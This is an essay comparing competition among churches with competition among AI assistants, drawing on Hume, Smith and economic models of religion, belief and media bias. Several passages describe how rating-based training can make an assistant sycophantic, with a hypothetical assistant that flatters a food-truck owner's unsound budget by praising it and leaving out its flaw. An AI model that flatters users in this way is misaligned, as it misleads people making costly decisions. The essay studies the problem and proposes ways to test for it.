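# Audience Demand and the Drift of AI Systems toward Comforting Beliefs

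## What the comparison between churches and AI assistants is about

Companies that sell AI assistants compete for users. Suppose a man plans to put his retirement savings into a food truck and asks an assistant to review his budget, which assumes he will sell 200 meals a day from the first week. The assistant could reassure him that the idea is original and the numbers look careful, then suggest five names for the truck. Or it could accurately tell him that he has no evidence for the sales figure his plan depends on, and that at half that figure his savings would run out before winter. He will probably enjoy the first answer more. He may also rate it higher, come back sooner and keep paying. If many users behave as he does, a company whose assistant reassures them will gain on competitors whose assistants give the bad news.

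Churches have faced a similar pressure for much longer than AI assistants have. Where people can choose their church, a preacher whose sermons displease them can lose the congregation and its money to a rival. Economists and sociologists of religion have studied how this competition affects what preachers say, and their findings may help us understand how competition might affect what assistants say.

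### The terms

A comforting claim is a statement that reassures or flatters its hearer, whether or not it is true. If the food-truck budget is sound, telling the man so is both comforting and correct. Sycophancy is a narrower term for an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the facts warrant, so it includes praise for a bad budget but not for a good one. Drift toward comfort is a gradual shift in what a supplier of beliefs says, toward comforting claims and away from what the evidence supports. It would occur if successive versions of an assistant were each slightly more likely than the last to praise weak plans, but one flattering answer is not enough.

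A religious market is the setting in which religious groups compete for people, who can join, switch or stay away. Churches do not charge for their services and survive on what members choose to give, as the economist Mukesh Eswaran points out in *Competition and Performance in the Marketplace for Religion* (2009). Strictness is how much a group demands of its members in conduct, time and separation from others. In *Of Credence and Collective Action* (2019), the political scientist Anthony Gill mentions the two-year mission that Mormons ask of young members, along with rules on food, alcohol and dress. A strict group can still offer comforting doctrine. It can, for example, forbid drink and dancing and promise eternal life to those who obey. Evidence that competition helps strict churches therefore does not by itself settle whether it helps comforting doctrine.

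Both churches and assistants deal heavily in credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Car repair is the standard example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that if a mechanic replaces an engine that needed only an adjustment, the driver cannot tell, because the car runs either way. The paper also gives some evidence that experts use this advantage. It cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

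Gill treats salvation as the extreme credence good because buyers cannot learn whether the promise was good until it is too late to get their money back. Advice from an AI system is a milder case. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) classes medical, financial and legal advice from language models as credence goods, like advice from human experts. If the food truck fails, its owner still does not know whether the advice was bad, since sound plans fail too. If it succeeds by luck, the flattery will look like good judgment. The comparison with churches should be weakest for requests whose results users can check, such as code that a programmer can run.

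Eswaran, drawing on Hume, adds that in religion the people who supply the good also supply the information about it. The preacher tells the congregation what salvation requires and offers to provide it. A user is in much the same position as the congregation when he asks an assistant whether its last answer was any good.

### How training on ratings works

An AI assistant can learn to flatter people without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text. The model can then continue almost any passage, but it isn't reliably useful to someone with a question. Next, the developers collect human judgments. A rater reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and the developers use many such comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust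 the assistant in many small steps so that its answers score higher on that prediction. This is called preference optimization, which means training a model to produce answers that people, or a model of people's judgments, rate higher. Some versions leave out the reward model and adjust the assistant on the comparisons directly, and a company can also use the approving and disapproving clicks of its ordinary users. Much of this is harmless, because people can usually recognise an answer that is clear and to the point. But a rating records what the rater liked, and a rater comparing two answers about a food truck may know no more about catering than the man who asked. If raters like praise, training will make praise more common, whether or not the facts support it.

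### Hume and Smith on paying the clergy

The argument about how competition affects preachers goes back to David Hume and his friend Adam Smith. In the *Henry VIII* chapter of his *History of England*, Hume asks why a state should maintain a church at all. He argues that most trades need no help from government, because the customers who benefit from them pay for them, and artisans improve their skill to increase their profits. Other occupations, such as those in the army, the navy and the magistracy, are necessary to the state but give no particular pleasure to any individual, so the state has to pay for them and guard against negligence. The clergy seem at first to belong with lawyers and physicians in the first group, because people who find consolation in a minister will support him, and the need to please them will keep him diligent.

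Hume thinks a wise legislator should prevent this diligence. A preacher who lives on his hearers' gifts will teach them to abhor every other sect, and will keep looking for novelties to rouse them when their devotion flags. He will adopt any tenet "that best suits the disorderly affections of the human frame", with no regard for truth or morals. Hume wants the state to pay the clergy fixed salaries to "bribe their indolence", so that they have no reason to do more than keep their flock from wandering off. In *Adam Smith's Economics of the Church*, the economist Paul Oslington points out the irony that Hume, having just said that some useful callings need public money, proposes a salary to reduce certain kinds of clerical effort he believes are oversupplied, rather than to subsidise an undersupplied service.

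Oslington explains that the remedy works only if the salary leaves the clergy nothing more to gain by exertion. Hume's example of failure is the Church of Rome, an established church that was rich but still let each priest add to his income from the offerings of the faithful, so the old motive survived. His account of the sale of indulgences (remissions of the penalties for sin) shows how he thought this worked. The right to the proceeds in Saxony and along the Baltic went to the pope's sister, who farmed it out to a former merchant named Arcemboldi. He gave the preaching to the Dominicans instead of the friars who usually did it there, and the Dominicans, eager to prove themselves worthy, made larger claims for indulgences than people were used to hearing. The story describes a drift toward comfort with a clear financial motive, but Hume disliked the Church of Rome, and it is better evidence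 of his theory than of what happened in Saxony. His other example is hatred of rival sects, which is not obviously comforting. Hume predicts that doctrine will follow the hearers' passions, whatever those are.

Adam Smith quotes this passage at length in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) and accepts much of it. He agrees that clergy who depend on voluntary gifts work harder than clergy with an endowment. The Methodists of his day had half the learning of the older dissenting ministers but drew the crowds, because the dissenters had acquired independent incomes and become respectable and rather dull. Smith compares begging friars to light troops who get no pay unless they plunder.

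Smith disagrees with Hume about what should follow. He says that states have very seldom endowed a church in order to calm it. Instead, a political party allied itself with a sect, and when the party won, the sect demanded a secure income as its share of the spoils. Smith argues that if politics had stayed out of religion, there would have been hundreds or thousands of small sects. Every teacher would have had to work hard to keep his followers, but none could have had much success, because all the others were doing the same. Surrounded by more opponents than friends, teachers would have learnt candour and moderation. The concessions they made to one another might in time have reduced most of their doctrines to a "pure and rational religion", free of absurdity and fanaticism. Smith had heard that something similar had happened in Pennsylvania, where the law favoured no sect.

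Summaries that present Smith as a champion of free competition among sects tend to omit his large reservations. He thinks zeal is harmless only where sects are very many and very small, and dangerous where there is a single tolerated sect, or two or three great ones whose teachers act in concert. But he also finds the morals of small sects often "disagreeably rigorous and unsocial", which he explains by demand. A week's dissipation can ruin a poor workman, so poor people respect austerity, and sects that recruit among them compete by carrying it to extremes. As remedies, he recommends that the state require anyone entering a liberal profession or public office to study science and philosophy, and that it leave theatres, music and dancing free to lift people's spirits. He also doubts that the law of any country will ever establish the pure and rational religion he hopes for, because popular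 superstition and enthusiasm have always influenced laws about religion.

Smith also did not trust congregations to choose their ministers. Where parishes elected their pastors, he reports, the clergy became fanatics or pretended to be, because fanatics won the elections. Scotland let parishioners buy the right of election cheaply for about twenty-two years, until an act under Queen Anne ended it because of the disorder. Clergy who depended on the gentry for promotion courted their patrons instead, sometimes by "the vilest flattery and assentation". Smith most admired the Presbyterian ministers of Scotland, Holland and Switzerland, whose pay was modest and so nearly equal that flattering a patron brought little reward. In 1755 the Church of Scotland supported 944 ministers on about £68,500, or some £73 each. The ministers he admired were salaried and served established churches, so Smith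 was closer to Hume's remedy than their dispute suggests.

Scholars still disagree about how far Smith favoured a free market in religion. Oslington sides with those who think his support was heavily qualified, and the texts support this reading. Szymkowiak (2017), in *Hume on Church Establishments, Secular Politics and History*, finds that Smith and Hume both wanted much the same thing, a religion that would not inflame politics, but differed over the means. He adds that Hume himself wavered, and in a later volume credited religious enthusiasm with fostering civil liberty. Eswaran has since built a model in which either man can be right. Smith's case should be applied to AI with care, because much of it concerns public order. A thousand tiny sects can teach nonsense without threatening public order, but a flattering answer can still harm the person who acts on it.

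### Matching the parts

In *Smithian Perspective on the Markets of Beliefs*, Peña López and Sánchez Santos treat the disagreement between Hume and Smith as one about markets for beliefs in general. On that reading, it applies to any supplier whose livelihood depends on what an audience is willing to hear, and the parts of a religious market correspond to those of the market for AI assistants.

| Part | Religious market | Market for AI assistants |
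|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Church | Assistant and the company behind it |
| Customer | Adherent | User |
| Content | Doctrine | Answers |
| Income | Donations | Revenue |
| Exit | Leaving a church | Switching products |

Churches take in substantial sums, and many churchgoers switch between them. Seabright (2024), in *The Economics of Religious Competition*, reports from surveys in Ghana that churchgoers gave 10 to 15 percent of their income and that about a fifth had changed church within five years. He also cites an estimate that US faith-based organisations took in $378 billion in 2016, more than Apple and Microsoft combined.

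The match between the columns is a hypothesis that still has to be tested. Two markets can have the same parts and behave differently, and these two differ in obvious ways. For example, a churchgoer joins a congregation, while most people use an assistant alone. If the match is good, the conditions that changed what churches taught (where their income came from, how easily members could leave, how many rivals there were) should change what assistants tell their users in the same direction. If they do not, the history of churches is of little use here except as an illustration.

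Competition changes content through several steps, any of which may turn out to be weak. First, people favour some beliefs for reasons unrelated to evidence. Suppliers then learn which beliefs these are, preachers from attendance and donations, and AI companies from ratings and renewed subscriptions. The content changes next, either because suppliers adapt or because customers leave those who don't. Finally, use changes what people want. A man who has grown used to praise may find a plain assessment of his next budget harsh, just as a congregation that has learnt to abhor other sects will look for a preacher who abhors them too. This last step can make the shift reinforce itself, whereas competition might otherwise change the content only once.

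Hume's and Smith's remedies act at different points along this route. Under Hume's proposal to pay preachers a salary, a preacher would still know what his hearers like but would gain nothing by supplying it. Smith's proposal to spread the study of science and philosophy would change what people like. The outcome depends heavily on those preferences. The workmen who joined the austere sects Smith described wanted severity, and competition led the sects to supply more of it.

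## Why people favour comforting beliefs

People sometimes turn down free information that could bring bad news. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, cite studies in which many people at risk of Huntington's disease or HIV refused a free, accurate and anonymous test. Another study they cite found that investors look up the value of their portfolios much more often on days when the market is up. This behaviour conflicts with economists' usual view of beliefs as tools for making decisions, such as whether to take an umbrella. On that view, nobody should turn down free information, because it can always be ignored and so can never hurt.

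People who favour comforting beliefs seem to care about what they believe as well as what happens to them. Economists call a belief motivated when a person holds it partly because it is pleasant or useful to hold, and not only because of the evidence. Motivated beliefs have a downside, because people act on them. The theories differ mainly in how they describe that downside and who bears it.

### The pleasure of looking forward

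Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, start from the fact that people enjoy looking forward to good things. A man who expects his food truck to thrive has a happier year than one who expects to lose his savings, whatever happens to the truck later. But he must also base his spending on that optimistic forecast, so if he expects to sell 200 meals a day, he will buy a kitchen big enough to cook them.

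Brunnermeier and Parker ask which beliefs would make a person happiest on average over his life, counting both the anticipation and the outcome. In their simplest case he invests in one period and spends the proceeds in the next. Leaving out discounting, his well-being is

W = ½ Ê[u(c)] + ½ E[u(c)]

Here c is what he has to spend and u(c) is the satisfaction he gets from it. Ê is the average using his own probabilities, and E is the average using the true ones. The first half of the sum is the pleasure of looking forward, and the second half is the satisfaction he can expect on the true odds. Optimism raises the first half, but it lowers the second because he chooses his investment using the wrong odds.

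The main result is that a little optimism usually leaves people better off. Near the best possible decision, a small mistake does almost no harm, just as a step away from a summit barely changes a climber's height, but the pleasure of optimism grows from the start. Suppose each percentage point by which a man exaggerates his chances gives him $10 worth of pleasure, and the harm from worse decisions, in dollars, is the square of the number of points. One point of exaggeration brings $10 of pleasure and $1 of harm. Five points bring $50 of pleasure and $25 of harm, which is the largest net gain, and at ten points the harm equals the pleasure. If the same exaggeration did four times as much harm, the largest net gain would come at one and a quarter points.

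In Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, people are more realistic when mistakes would do them more harm. The theory also explains why people buy lottery tickets, which are bad investments but let them dream about a large prize for little money. Brunnermeier and Parker conjecture, but do not prove, that people who face the same problem repeatedly judge the odds better because their losses would otherwise add up. They assume that people automatically, and without being aware of it, weigh the comfort of a belief against the harm it might cause.

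Bénabou and Tirole focus more on how people manage to believe what they want. In their framework, a person receives bad news, lives for a time with whatever belief he has made of it, and finally learns the truth and suffers the consequences of his mistakes. Facing the news helps him decide better but leaves him living with grim prospects in the meantime, while explaining it away makes life easier until what they call "the day of reckoning". The experiments they review suggest that people tend to explain bad news away. In one, students who learned that they had underestimated average earnings by $1,000 raised the forecast of their own earnings by $347, while those who learned that they had overestimated by the same amount cut theirs by only $159. In another, researchers showed people test questions they had never seen before, and 56 percent "remembered" answering them correctly. Intelligence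 does not seem to protect people much against this tendency. Those who score well on tests of numeracy and reflection are often better than others at explaining away evidence on politically charged subjects.

Bénabou and Tirole also stress that a belief can be useful without being pleasant. Confidence helps people persevere, but a student who needs a reason to study may do better to believe that the next exam will be hard. They call religion "the number one form of valued beliefs" and say that it typically supplies both reassurance and self-discipline. A churchgoer who struggles with drink might value a frightening sermon because it keeps him sober. Explaining why people value beliefs therefore does not necessarily explain why they want comfort, and the theory is consistent with the severe sects that Smith described.

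### When someone else bears the cost

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that people are more irrational when acting on a mistaken belief costs them less wealth. He calls this pattern rational irrationality. A surgeon may like to think that he operates well when drunk, but acting on that belief would destroy his career. If he votes on foolish ideas about trade policy, nothing happens to him, because one vote almost never decides an election.

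*Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, a set of encyclopedia entries, contains a numerical example. Suppose restrictions on imports would cost each voter $1,000, and each voter gets $10 worth of satisfaction from believing that they make the country richer. The expected cost of the belief to a voter is $1,000 times the chance that their vote decides the election, so the belief is worth keeping as long as that chance is below 1 percent. If the chance is one in a million, the expected cost is a tenth of a cent. But if everyone reasons this way, the restrictions pass, and each voter ends up $990 worse off.

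Suppose one of these voters owns a workshop, and the same belief leads her to turn down a foreign supplier and pay $1,000 more for parts this month. She bears the whole loss herself, and it far exceeds her $10 of satisfaction. If the belief instead gave her $10 of satisfaction every month and the $1,000 loss came only after ten years, she would first have enjoyed $1,200 worth of comfort, which is more than the loss. The belief is equally mistaken in every case, but how much of the loss she bears, and how soon, varies.

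Caplan thinks people keep their critical faculties on "standby" until a mistake becomes dangerous. Someone who is sure that world poverty will get worse often becomes less sure when a listener offers a bet. Stalin's government promoted a quack theory of heredity that suited Marxist doctrine, and this badly damaged Soviet farming. Marxist philosophers also objected to relativity and quantum mechanics, but the government gave way on these after the physicist in charge of the atomic project told its political chief that there would be no bomb without them. Caplan admits that examples like these cannot prove him right, and most have other possible explanations.

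The claim that voters lose nothing by being wrong also has a problem. Caplan accepts that it implies they should believe whatever pleases them most, without limit. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Myth of the Rational Academic*, asks why the results are not far worse than they are. He suggests that conformism both encourages political irrationality and restrains it. If so, the consequences of holding a belief include what other people think of the believer. A congregation can impose those consequences, but an AI assistant used in private mostly cannot, because no neighbour hears the conversation.

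### People who supply the reasons

In *The marketplace of rationalizations*, the philosopher Williams (2022) argues that people can adopt a pleasant belief only if they can find reasons that seem to support it. No amount of money, for example, could get a person to believe that the moon is made of cheese. Finding supporting reasons takes work, and when many people want the same belief, others can do the work for them in return for money, attention or status. Williams compares these suppliers to defence lawyers, whose clients shop around because some lawyers make a much better case than others. The comparison is imperfect, because everyone knows which side a lawyer is on, while a supplier of comforting reasons has to look impartial or the reasons lose their value.

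On this account, most of what the suppliers sell should be true, because a claim cannot reassure a customer who knows it is false. Suppliers should therefore rely more on selection and emphasis than on lies. Williams cites research showing that newspapers with mainly Democratic readers gave more space to scandals involving Republicans, and vice versa. An assistant could flatter the food truck owner in the same way, by listing the real strengths of his plan and leaving out the sales figure.

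Williams also expects demand to rise when a cherished belief is threatened. Church attendance during wars and economic depressions is a rough test of this for religion.

Most of Williams's evidence comes from American political media. A newspaper's slant follows the politics of its readers. Once researchers allow for readers' politics and geography, two papers with the same owner are no more alike in slant than two picked at random. It is harder to show that readers want reassurance rather than information from a source they trust. A reader who thinks conservatives are usually right has good reason to expect a conservative paper to be more accurate. Williams replies that partisans will pay to avoid hearing the other side, which is hard to explain if they are seeking the truth. He also grants that biased media inflame the loyalties they cater to, and so partly create the demand they meet.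 He describes the whole article as speculative.

A more basic objection is that people may not know any better. Jeffrey Friedman raises it against Caplan in Cato Unbound's *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006), and it applies to Williams too. Voters who have never read any economics, or who tried and found it hard, are mistaken about it without being irrational. Caplan answers that ignorance should produce scattered errors and modest opinions, whereas voters err in the same direction and are very sure of themselves. This is only partly convincing, because people who share the same misleading experience will make the same mistake without any motive. For example, people who watched the sun cross the sky concluded that it moves around the earth.

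The dispute matters for anyone who sells advice. If the man with the food truck just doesn't know much about catering, he will be grateful for the correction, and an honest assistant will gain a customer. If he wants to believe in his truck, he may switch to another assistant. Most people probably lack some information and also want to believe, and experiments with AI users have begun to study how much each matters.

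It is also unclear how far a theory built on party loyalty applies to a person using an AI system alone. Williams thinks the wish for optimistic beliefs about health or investments is common enough to support its own market, but he mentions this only in passing and gives no evidence. In his account, a drug user who wants to deny his problem has to invent his own excuses, because no one can make a living writing excuses for one man. But an AI system can produce a case tailored to one user's belief in seconds, at almost no cost, so the market Williams describes could extend to beliefs that only one person wants to hold.

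### Two models of what suppliers do

Many readers do not regard slant in news as a defect, according to the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and his collaborator Andrei Shleifer. If they did, competition ought to reduce it, just as competition among carmakers has reduced how often cars need repair. But *another view of news bias as selling point* reports Mullainathan's observation that twenty years of growing competition had brought more talk of bias, not less.

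Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant stories to suit them. A Harvard Magazine article of the same title gives their example, in which unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 percent and two papers slant the story differently without printing a false number. One announces that recession fears are growing and prints a photograph of a long queue for benefits. The other says that the rate "inched up" and finds a strategist who thinks the news is good for shares.

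*The Market for News*, by Mullainathan and Shleifer, uses a location model, in which suppliers choose positions on a line of tastes and each customer picks the nearest. Here the line runs from the political left to the right. A reader's position is what she already believes, and the further a newspaper is from it, the less she enjoys reading it. If all readers share the same beliefs, every newspaper moves to their position, and competition lowers prices without improving accuracy. If readers' beliefs vary, two newspapers with the same slant could compete only on price, so each does better by moving away from the other, and both end up at extreme positions with loyal audiences. Someone who read both could work out roughly what had happened, though few people have a reason to. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that variety among readers does more for accuracy than competition itself.

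Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, model how news can become slanted even when readers want only the truth. Readers cannot tell directly which newspapers are reliable, so they judge them partly by how plausible their reports are. In an invented example, a reader is 80 percent sure that a policy has failed. She thinks a certain newspaper is equally likely to be good, meaning it always reports the truth, or bad, meaning its reports are no better than coin tosses. If it reports failure, she should raise her estimate that it is good from 50 to about 62 percent. If it reports success, she should lower it to about 29 percent. Her reasoning is correct, but it gives a newspaper that cares about its reputation a motive to report that the policy failed, even when its reporters have found otherwise.

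Prompt feedback weakens this motive. Suppose the reader learns the next day that the policy succeeded. She then knows that a paper which reported failure is bad, and her estimate of the chance that a paper which reported success is good rises to 67 percent. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predict less bias where readers get independent evidence of the truth. A summary in Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006) adds the converse prediction, that there will be more bias in stories whose outcome stays unknown for some time. Gentzkow and Shapiro also find that competition between separately owned outlets can reduce bias, presumably because readers can check each outlet against the others.

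The two models reach different conclusions about competition because they make different assumptions about readers. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers want confirmation itself, so a newspaper that turns out to be wrong has still given them something they wanted, and a new competitor may just cater to another group. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, readers use agreement only as a sign of quality and stop relying on it once they have a better one. Their model also implies that an AI company could end up with a flattering assistant even if no user enjoyed flattery, because a rater who honestly wants the best answer, but believes the food-truck budget is sound, will tend to think less of an answer that finds fault with it.

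In both models, suppliers lean toward what customers already believe, which is not always comforting. Williams makes this criticism of Mullainathan and Shleifer, whose readers want any existing belief confirmed, even one they would happily give up. The theories make different predictions when a user is pessimistic without good reason. If a man with a sound business plan is convinced that he will fail, an assistant trying to seem reliable to him would agree, while one that tells him what he would like to believe would reassure him. Bénabou and Tirole report that most people who doubt their own abilities read ambiguous feedback favourably, which suggests that many would prefer reassurance.

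### Where drift should be strongest

The theories support the testable prediction that drift toward comfort should be strongest where claims are pleasant, hard to check, and of little harm to the believer if wrong, at least within the time he cares about. Such beliefs can still do great damage to other people.

Promises about the afterlife meet all three conditions unless they lead the believer to make large sacrifices. So does praise for a poem that its writer will never try to publish. Praise for code that has to run meets none of the conditions very well, because if the code fails, the programmer finds out within minutes and has to fix it. The food truck is a harder case because good news about it is pleasant and difficult to check for months, but being wrong could cost the man his savings. Brunnermeier and Parker would expect the high stakes to make him more realistic. But realism protects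 him only if he can tell an honest assessment from a flattering one, and he went to the assistant because he could not assess the plan himself.

Researchers could test the prediction by giving successive versions of an assistant matched requests that differ in only one of these respects. For example, they could use two equally flawed plans, only one of which the user can check the same afternoon. If flattery grew just as fast for the plan the user could check, checkability would not be controlling it. A more likely cause would then be a general habit of agreeing with people that the assistant had learned in training.

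## How competition changes what churches teach: the models

The sociologist Peter Berger argued in a 1963 article, *A Market Model for the Analysis of Ecumenicity*, and again in his book *The Sacred Canopy* (1967), that churches which have to win their members let consumer preference shape what they teach. A church can teach what it likes as long as law or custom obliges people to belong to it. Once they are free to stay away, it has to attract them, and unpopular teachings come under pressure. Berger thought that people who spent the week in a secular world would prefer a religion that fitted into it, so preachers would say less about miracles and more about family life and peace of mind, though tradition would limit how quickly their teaching changed. He also expected rival churches to become more alike, because they were trying to attract the same public, and to compete through small differences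 in presentation.

Berger's reasoning is much the same as Hume's, though his churchgoers want something gentler than Hume's, who enjoyed hearing rival sects abused. Both arguments depend on what people want from a church and whether they all want the same thing. Economists have since built models with explicit assumptions about both, and in some of these models competition makes churches stricter.

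### Choosing how strict to be

In *Why Hasn't Economic Growth Killed Religion?* (2005), the economist Michael McBride places churches on a line from strictness 0, where a church demands nothing, to strictness 1, much as Mullainathan and Shleifer placed newspapers on a line from left to right. Each person has an ideal strictness and likes a church less the further it is from that ideal, in either direction. A woman whose ideal is 0.6 would be equally dissatisfied with a church at 0.5 and one at 0.7. She can also join no church, and McBride treats this outside option as choosing strictness 0.

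Suppose that people's ideals spread evenly along the line and that there is only one church, at strictness s. Everyone who wants something stricter than s will join, because nothing else comes closer. People who want something laxer will join if their ideal is nearer to s than to 0, which means anywhere above s/2. The church therefore attracts a share of the population equal to

1 − s/2

A church with no competitors attracts 60 percent of people at a strictness of 0.8 and 90 percent at 0.2. It loses no members by softening, since its strictest members have nowhere else to go, and it gains people who had been staying at home. A church that wants as many members as possible will keep softening until it demands almost nothing. McBride's example is the Church of Sweden, in which 95 percent of Swedes were registered while 2 percent attended on a given Sunday.

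This church softens as Berger predicted, even though it has no rivals, because people can stay away. McBride (2007), in *Religious Pluralism and Religious Participation*, imagines a town whose leading citizens prefer a strictness of 5/8 and make it too expensive for any other church to operate. If they also harass people who belong to no church, their own church can stay at 5/8 and still enrol the whole town.

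To bring in rivals, McBride assumes that a church with a share m of the population takes in Am and costs c to run, where A is what it would take in if everyone belonged. Its founders could earn π in another occupation, so they open a church only if m is greater than (c + π)/A. In his 2005 example, A is 6 and c + π is 1, so a church needs more than a sixth of the population. Some churches choose their positions early and cannot change them. Other founders then look at the gaps and decide whether to open. One stable outcome has three churches, at 5/6, 3/6 and 1/6.

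| Church | Ideal strictness of those who join | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| At 5/6 | Above 4/6 | 2/6 (33%) |
| At 3/6 | Between 2/6 and 4/6 | 2/6 (33%) |
| At 1/6 | Between 1/12 and 2/6 | 1.5/6 (25%) |
| None | Below 1/12 | 0.5/6 (8%) |

The threat of a newcomer keeps the strictest church at 5/6. If nobody reacted, it would have the same motive to soften as the lone church had, because choosing 4/6 would give it everyone above 7/12, or 42 percent of the population instead of 33. But a newcomer could then open just on its strict side and take almost everyone above 4/6, which is nearly a third of the population and about twice what the newcomer needs. The softer church would keep only the twelfth of the population between 7/12 and 4/6, and would lose money. At 5/6 it is safe, because the sixth of the population that wants something stricter is just too small to support a newcomer.

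For a similar reason, a new church has nothing to gain by opening between two existing ones. Each gap is 2/6 wide, and the new church would win half of it, or 1/6, which is exactly the share at which it breaks even. McBride finds other stable arrangements, including one with four churches, but the strictest church is at 5/6 in all of them.

The threat of a rival can keep a church strict even if no second church ever opens. In one of McBride's later examples, a small town has room for only one church, because a church needs half the population to survive. That church settles at a strictness of 1/2, and a quarter of the town stays home. It would attract more people at 0.4 if it were safe from rivals, but a newcomer could then take nearly all of the 60 percent of the town that wants something stricter, enough to survive.

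On these assumptions, Berger was wrong both that competition softens churches and that it makes them more alike. The average strictness people live under, counting those who stay at home as zero, is just under a half with three churches and close to zero with one protected church. Easier entry also spreads churches further apart. If c + π fell from 1 to 0.5, the same formula would give six churches, with the strictest at 11/12.

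### What higher wages do

Strict rules cost people more when they can earn more. A ban on Saturday work, for instance, costs a well-paid lawyer more income than it costs someone who cannot find a job. McBride therefore assumes that ideal strictness falls as wages rise. If higher wages lower everyone's ideal by a fifth, so that ideals run from 0 to 0.8, the three churches settle at about 0.67, 0.4 and 0.13, and each keeps its share of the population. Every church has become a fifth less strict, but counts of churches and members would not show it. This is close to the change Berger described, but it comes from a change in what people want, not in the number of competitors.

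Growth can also lead to stricter churches. If wages become more unequal, people's ideals spread out, and there may be enough people who want a very strict church to support one stricter than before. Higher wages draw potential founders into other work, which leaves fewer churches, while better technology makes churches cheaper to run. One of McBride's examples is a church in Roseville, California, that built keypads into the armrests of its 330 seats. During the service, the pastor asked the congregation multiple-choice questions on matters such as spending habits and adjusted his sermon on the spot. McBride does not try to say which of these effects is largest. The paper opens with Berger's 1997 admission that he and most of his colleagues had been "basically wrong" to expect modern life to drive religion out.

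The churches in McBride's model want members, whereas those in an earlier model of strictness by Barros and Garoupa (2002), as McBride describes it, want to make their members as well off as possible. The earlier model covers markets with one or two churches and no newcomers. It allows for people who mind a church that is too strict more than one that is too lax.

A church's aim can matter as much as its competitors. If the lone church in McBride's setting tried to maximise its members' total benefit relative to joining no church, it would settle at a strictness of 2/3 and enrol two thirds of the population. Lowering strictness further would attract people who barely care about religion, and their gains would not make up for what the committed members lost. If the same church tried only to maximise membership, it would lower its strictness toward zero.

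### Diluting the message

People in McBride's model know how strict each church is and how strict they want it to be. Eswaran studies what happens when members have to take the church's word for what religion requires. His people differ in the style of religion that suits them, and he places them around a circle, so that no style is more extreme than any other. They all want to be devout, and they believe that this takes both time and money. If t is the share of her time that a member gives to religion and p is the share of her income that she donates, she thinks her devotion amounts to

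min{kt, p}

How devout a member feels depends on t, the share of her time she gives to the church, and p, the share of her income she donates. Her devoutness equals the smaller of kt and p, so letting either exceed the other adds nothing. The church chooses k, which Eswaran calls its laxity. If k is 1, a member who donates 4 percent of her income should also give 4 percent of her time. If k is 2, she can give 2 percent of her time and feel just as devout. Eswaran proves that when a church raises k, its members give less time and more money, and believe themselves better off.

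In Eswaran's view, only the time makes anyone more pious, so a high k is a comforting but false claim that profits the church. The churches in his model care about their members' piety as well as their own income, and they have to cover their costs. A church that cared only about piety would set k at zero, receive no donations and close.

New churches affect piety in two opposite ways. Variety raises it, because people find it easier to practise a religion that suits them. With one church on a circle with a circumference of one unit, the average person is 0.25 units from it. A second church on the opposite side reduces that distance to 0.125. But the gains shrink quickly. When churches are evenly spaced, a ninth reduces the average distance only from about 0.031 to 0.028.

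Competition lowers piety because churches try to attract the people who live midway between them. Suppose two churches each have half the population. If one relaxes its teaching, people on the border will find it more attractive and switch. The other church has the same motive, so both relax their teaching, and each still has half the population. If there are many churches, each may also be so small that it has to relax its teaching to pay its bills.

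A new church in a concentrated market usually does more good by adding variety than harm through dilution, but in a crowded market it adds very little variety and the dilution continues. Eswaran could not derive the turning point in general, so he simulated the model with parameter values he chose. Total piety rose until there were eight churches and then declined, but free entry produced nine. Other values would give other numbers, and one church too many is not a disaster. The simulation mainly shows that free entry can produce more churches than the number that maximizes piety, and that someone who looked only at the first few entrants would not predict this.

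In Eswaran's model, a single church with several religious orders, such as the Carmelites and the Jesuits, produces more piety than competing churches do. Eight orders offer as much variety as eight churches, but the leadership sets one standard for all of them, so they cannot attract members by lowering it. This result holds only if the leaders care about piety. Eswaran concedes that nobody can challenge a monopoly's reading of scripture, and that competition from Protestants largely ended the sale of indulgences.

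His model also gives partial support to Hume's idea of paying the clergy. A subsidy allows a lone church struggling to cover its costs to ask for more prayer and less money. If the church already covers its costs comfortably, the subsidy changes nothing, because the church was already teaching what it preferred.

Eswaran's measure of piety is questionable because it credits a parishioner for hours spent in prayer but not for paying for a soup kitchen. A more important limitation for comparing the models is that everyone in his would choose the laxer of two otherwise equally suitable churches. Since nobody wants strictness, a church cannot support itself by offering it. In McBride's model, some people want a demanding church and can recognise one. Which model fits a particular market depends largely on how many such people there are.

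### Why a church might gain by being strict

The appeal of a demanding church is not obvious. McBride simply assumes that stricter churches give their members more in return. Eswaran suggests that people may join one to put distractions out of reach, as with the churchgoer who values a frightening sermon because it keeps him sober. The economist Laurence Iannaccone gave the best-known explanation in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992) and developed it further in *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994). His explanation concerns how members affect one another, which Eswaran deliberately leaves out.

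Iannaccone treats religion as a club good, a benefit that members produce together, so each member's effort affects what the others receive. Hymns sound better when everybody sings, and a sick member gets more visits in a congregation where people look after each other. But free riders, members who do very little, can still enjoy most of these benefits. A church cannot easily measure members' enthusiasm and charge them for a shortfall, but it can see whether they wear the right clothes or drink coffee. Iannaccone argues that odd, burdensome rules about such things keep free riders out.

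In an invented example, a congregation has equal numbers of committed and half-hearted members, and everyone gets a benefit equal to twice the average participation. Participation is 1 for the committed and 0.2 for the half-hearted, so the average is 0.6 and each member gets 1.2. The church then requires a peculiar style of dress, which is a burden of 0.3 to a committed member and more than 2 to a half-hearted one. The half-hearted leave, since even a fully committed congregation would give them no more than 2. Average participation rises to 1, and each remaining member gets 2, or 1.7 after subtracting that burden.

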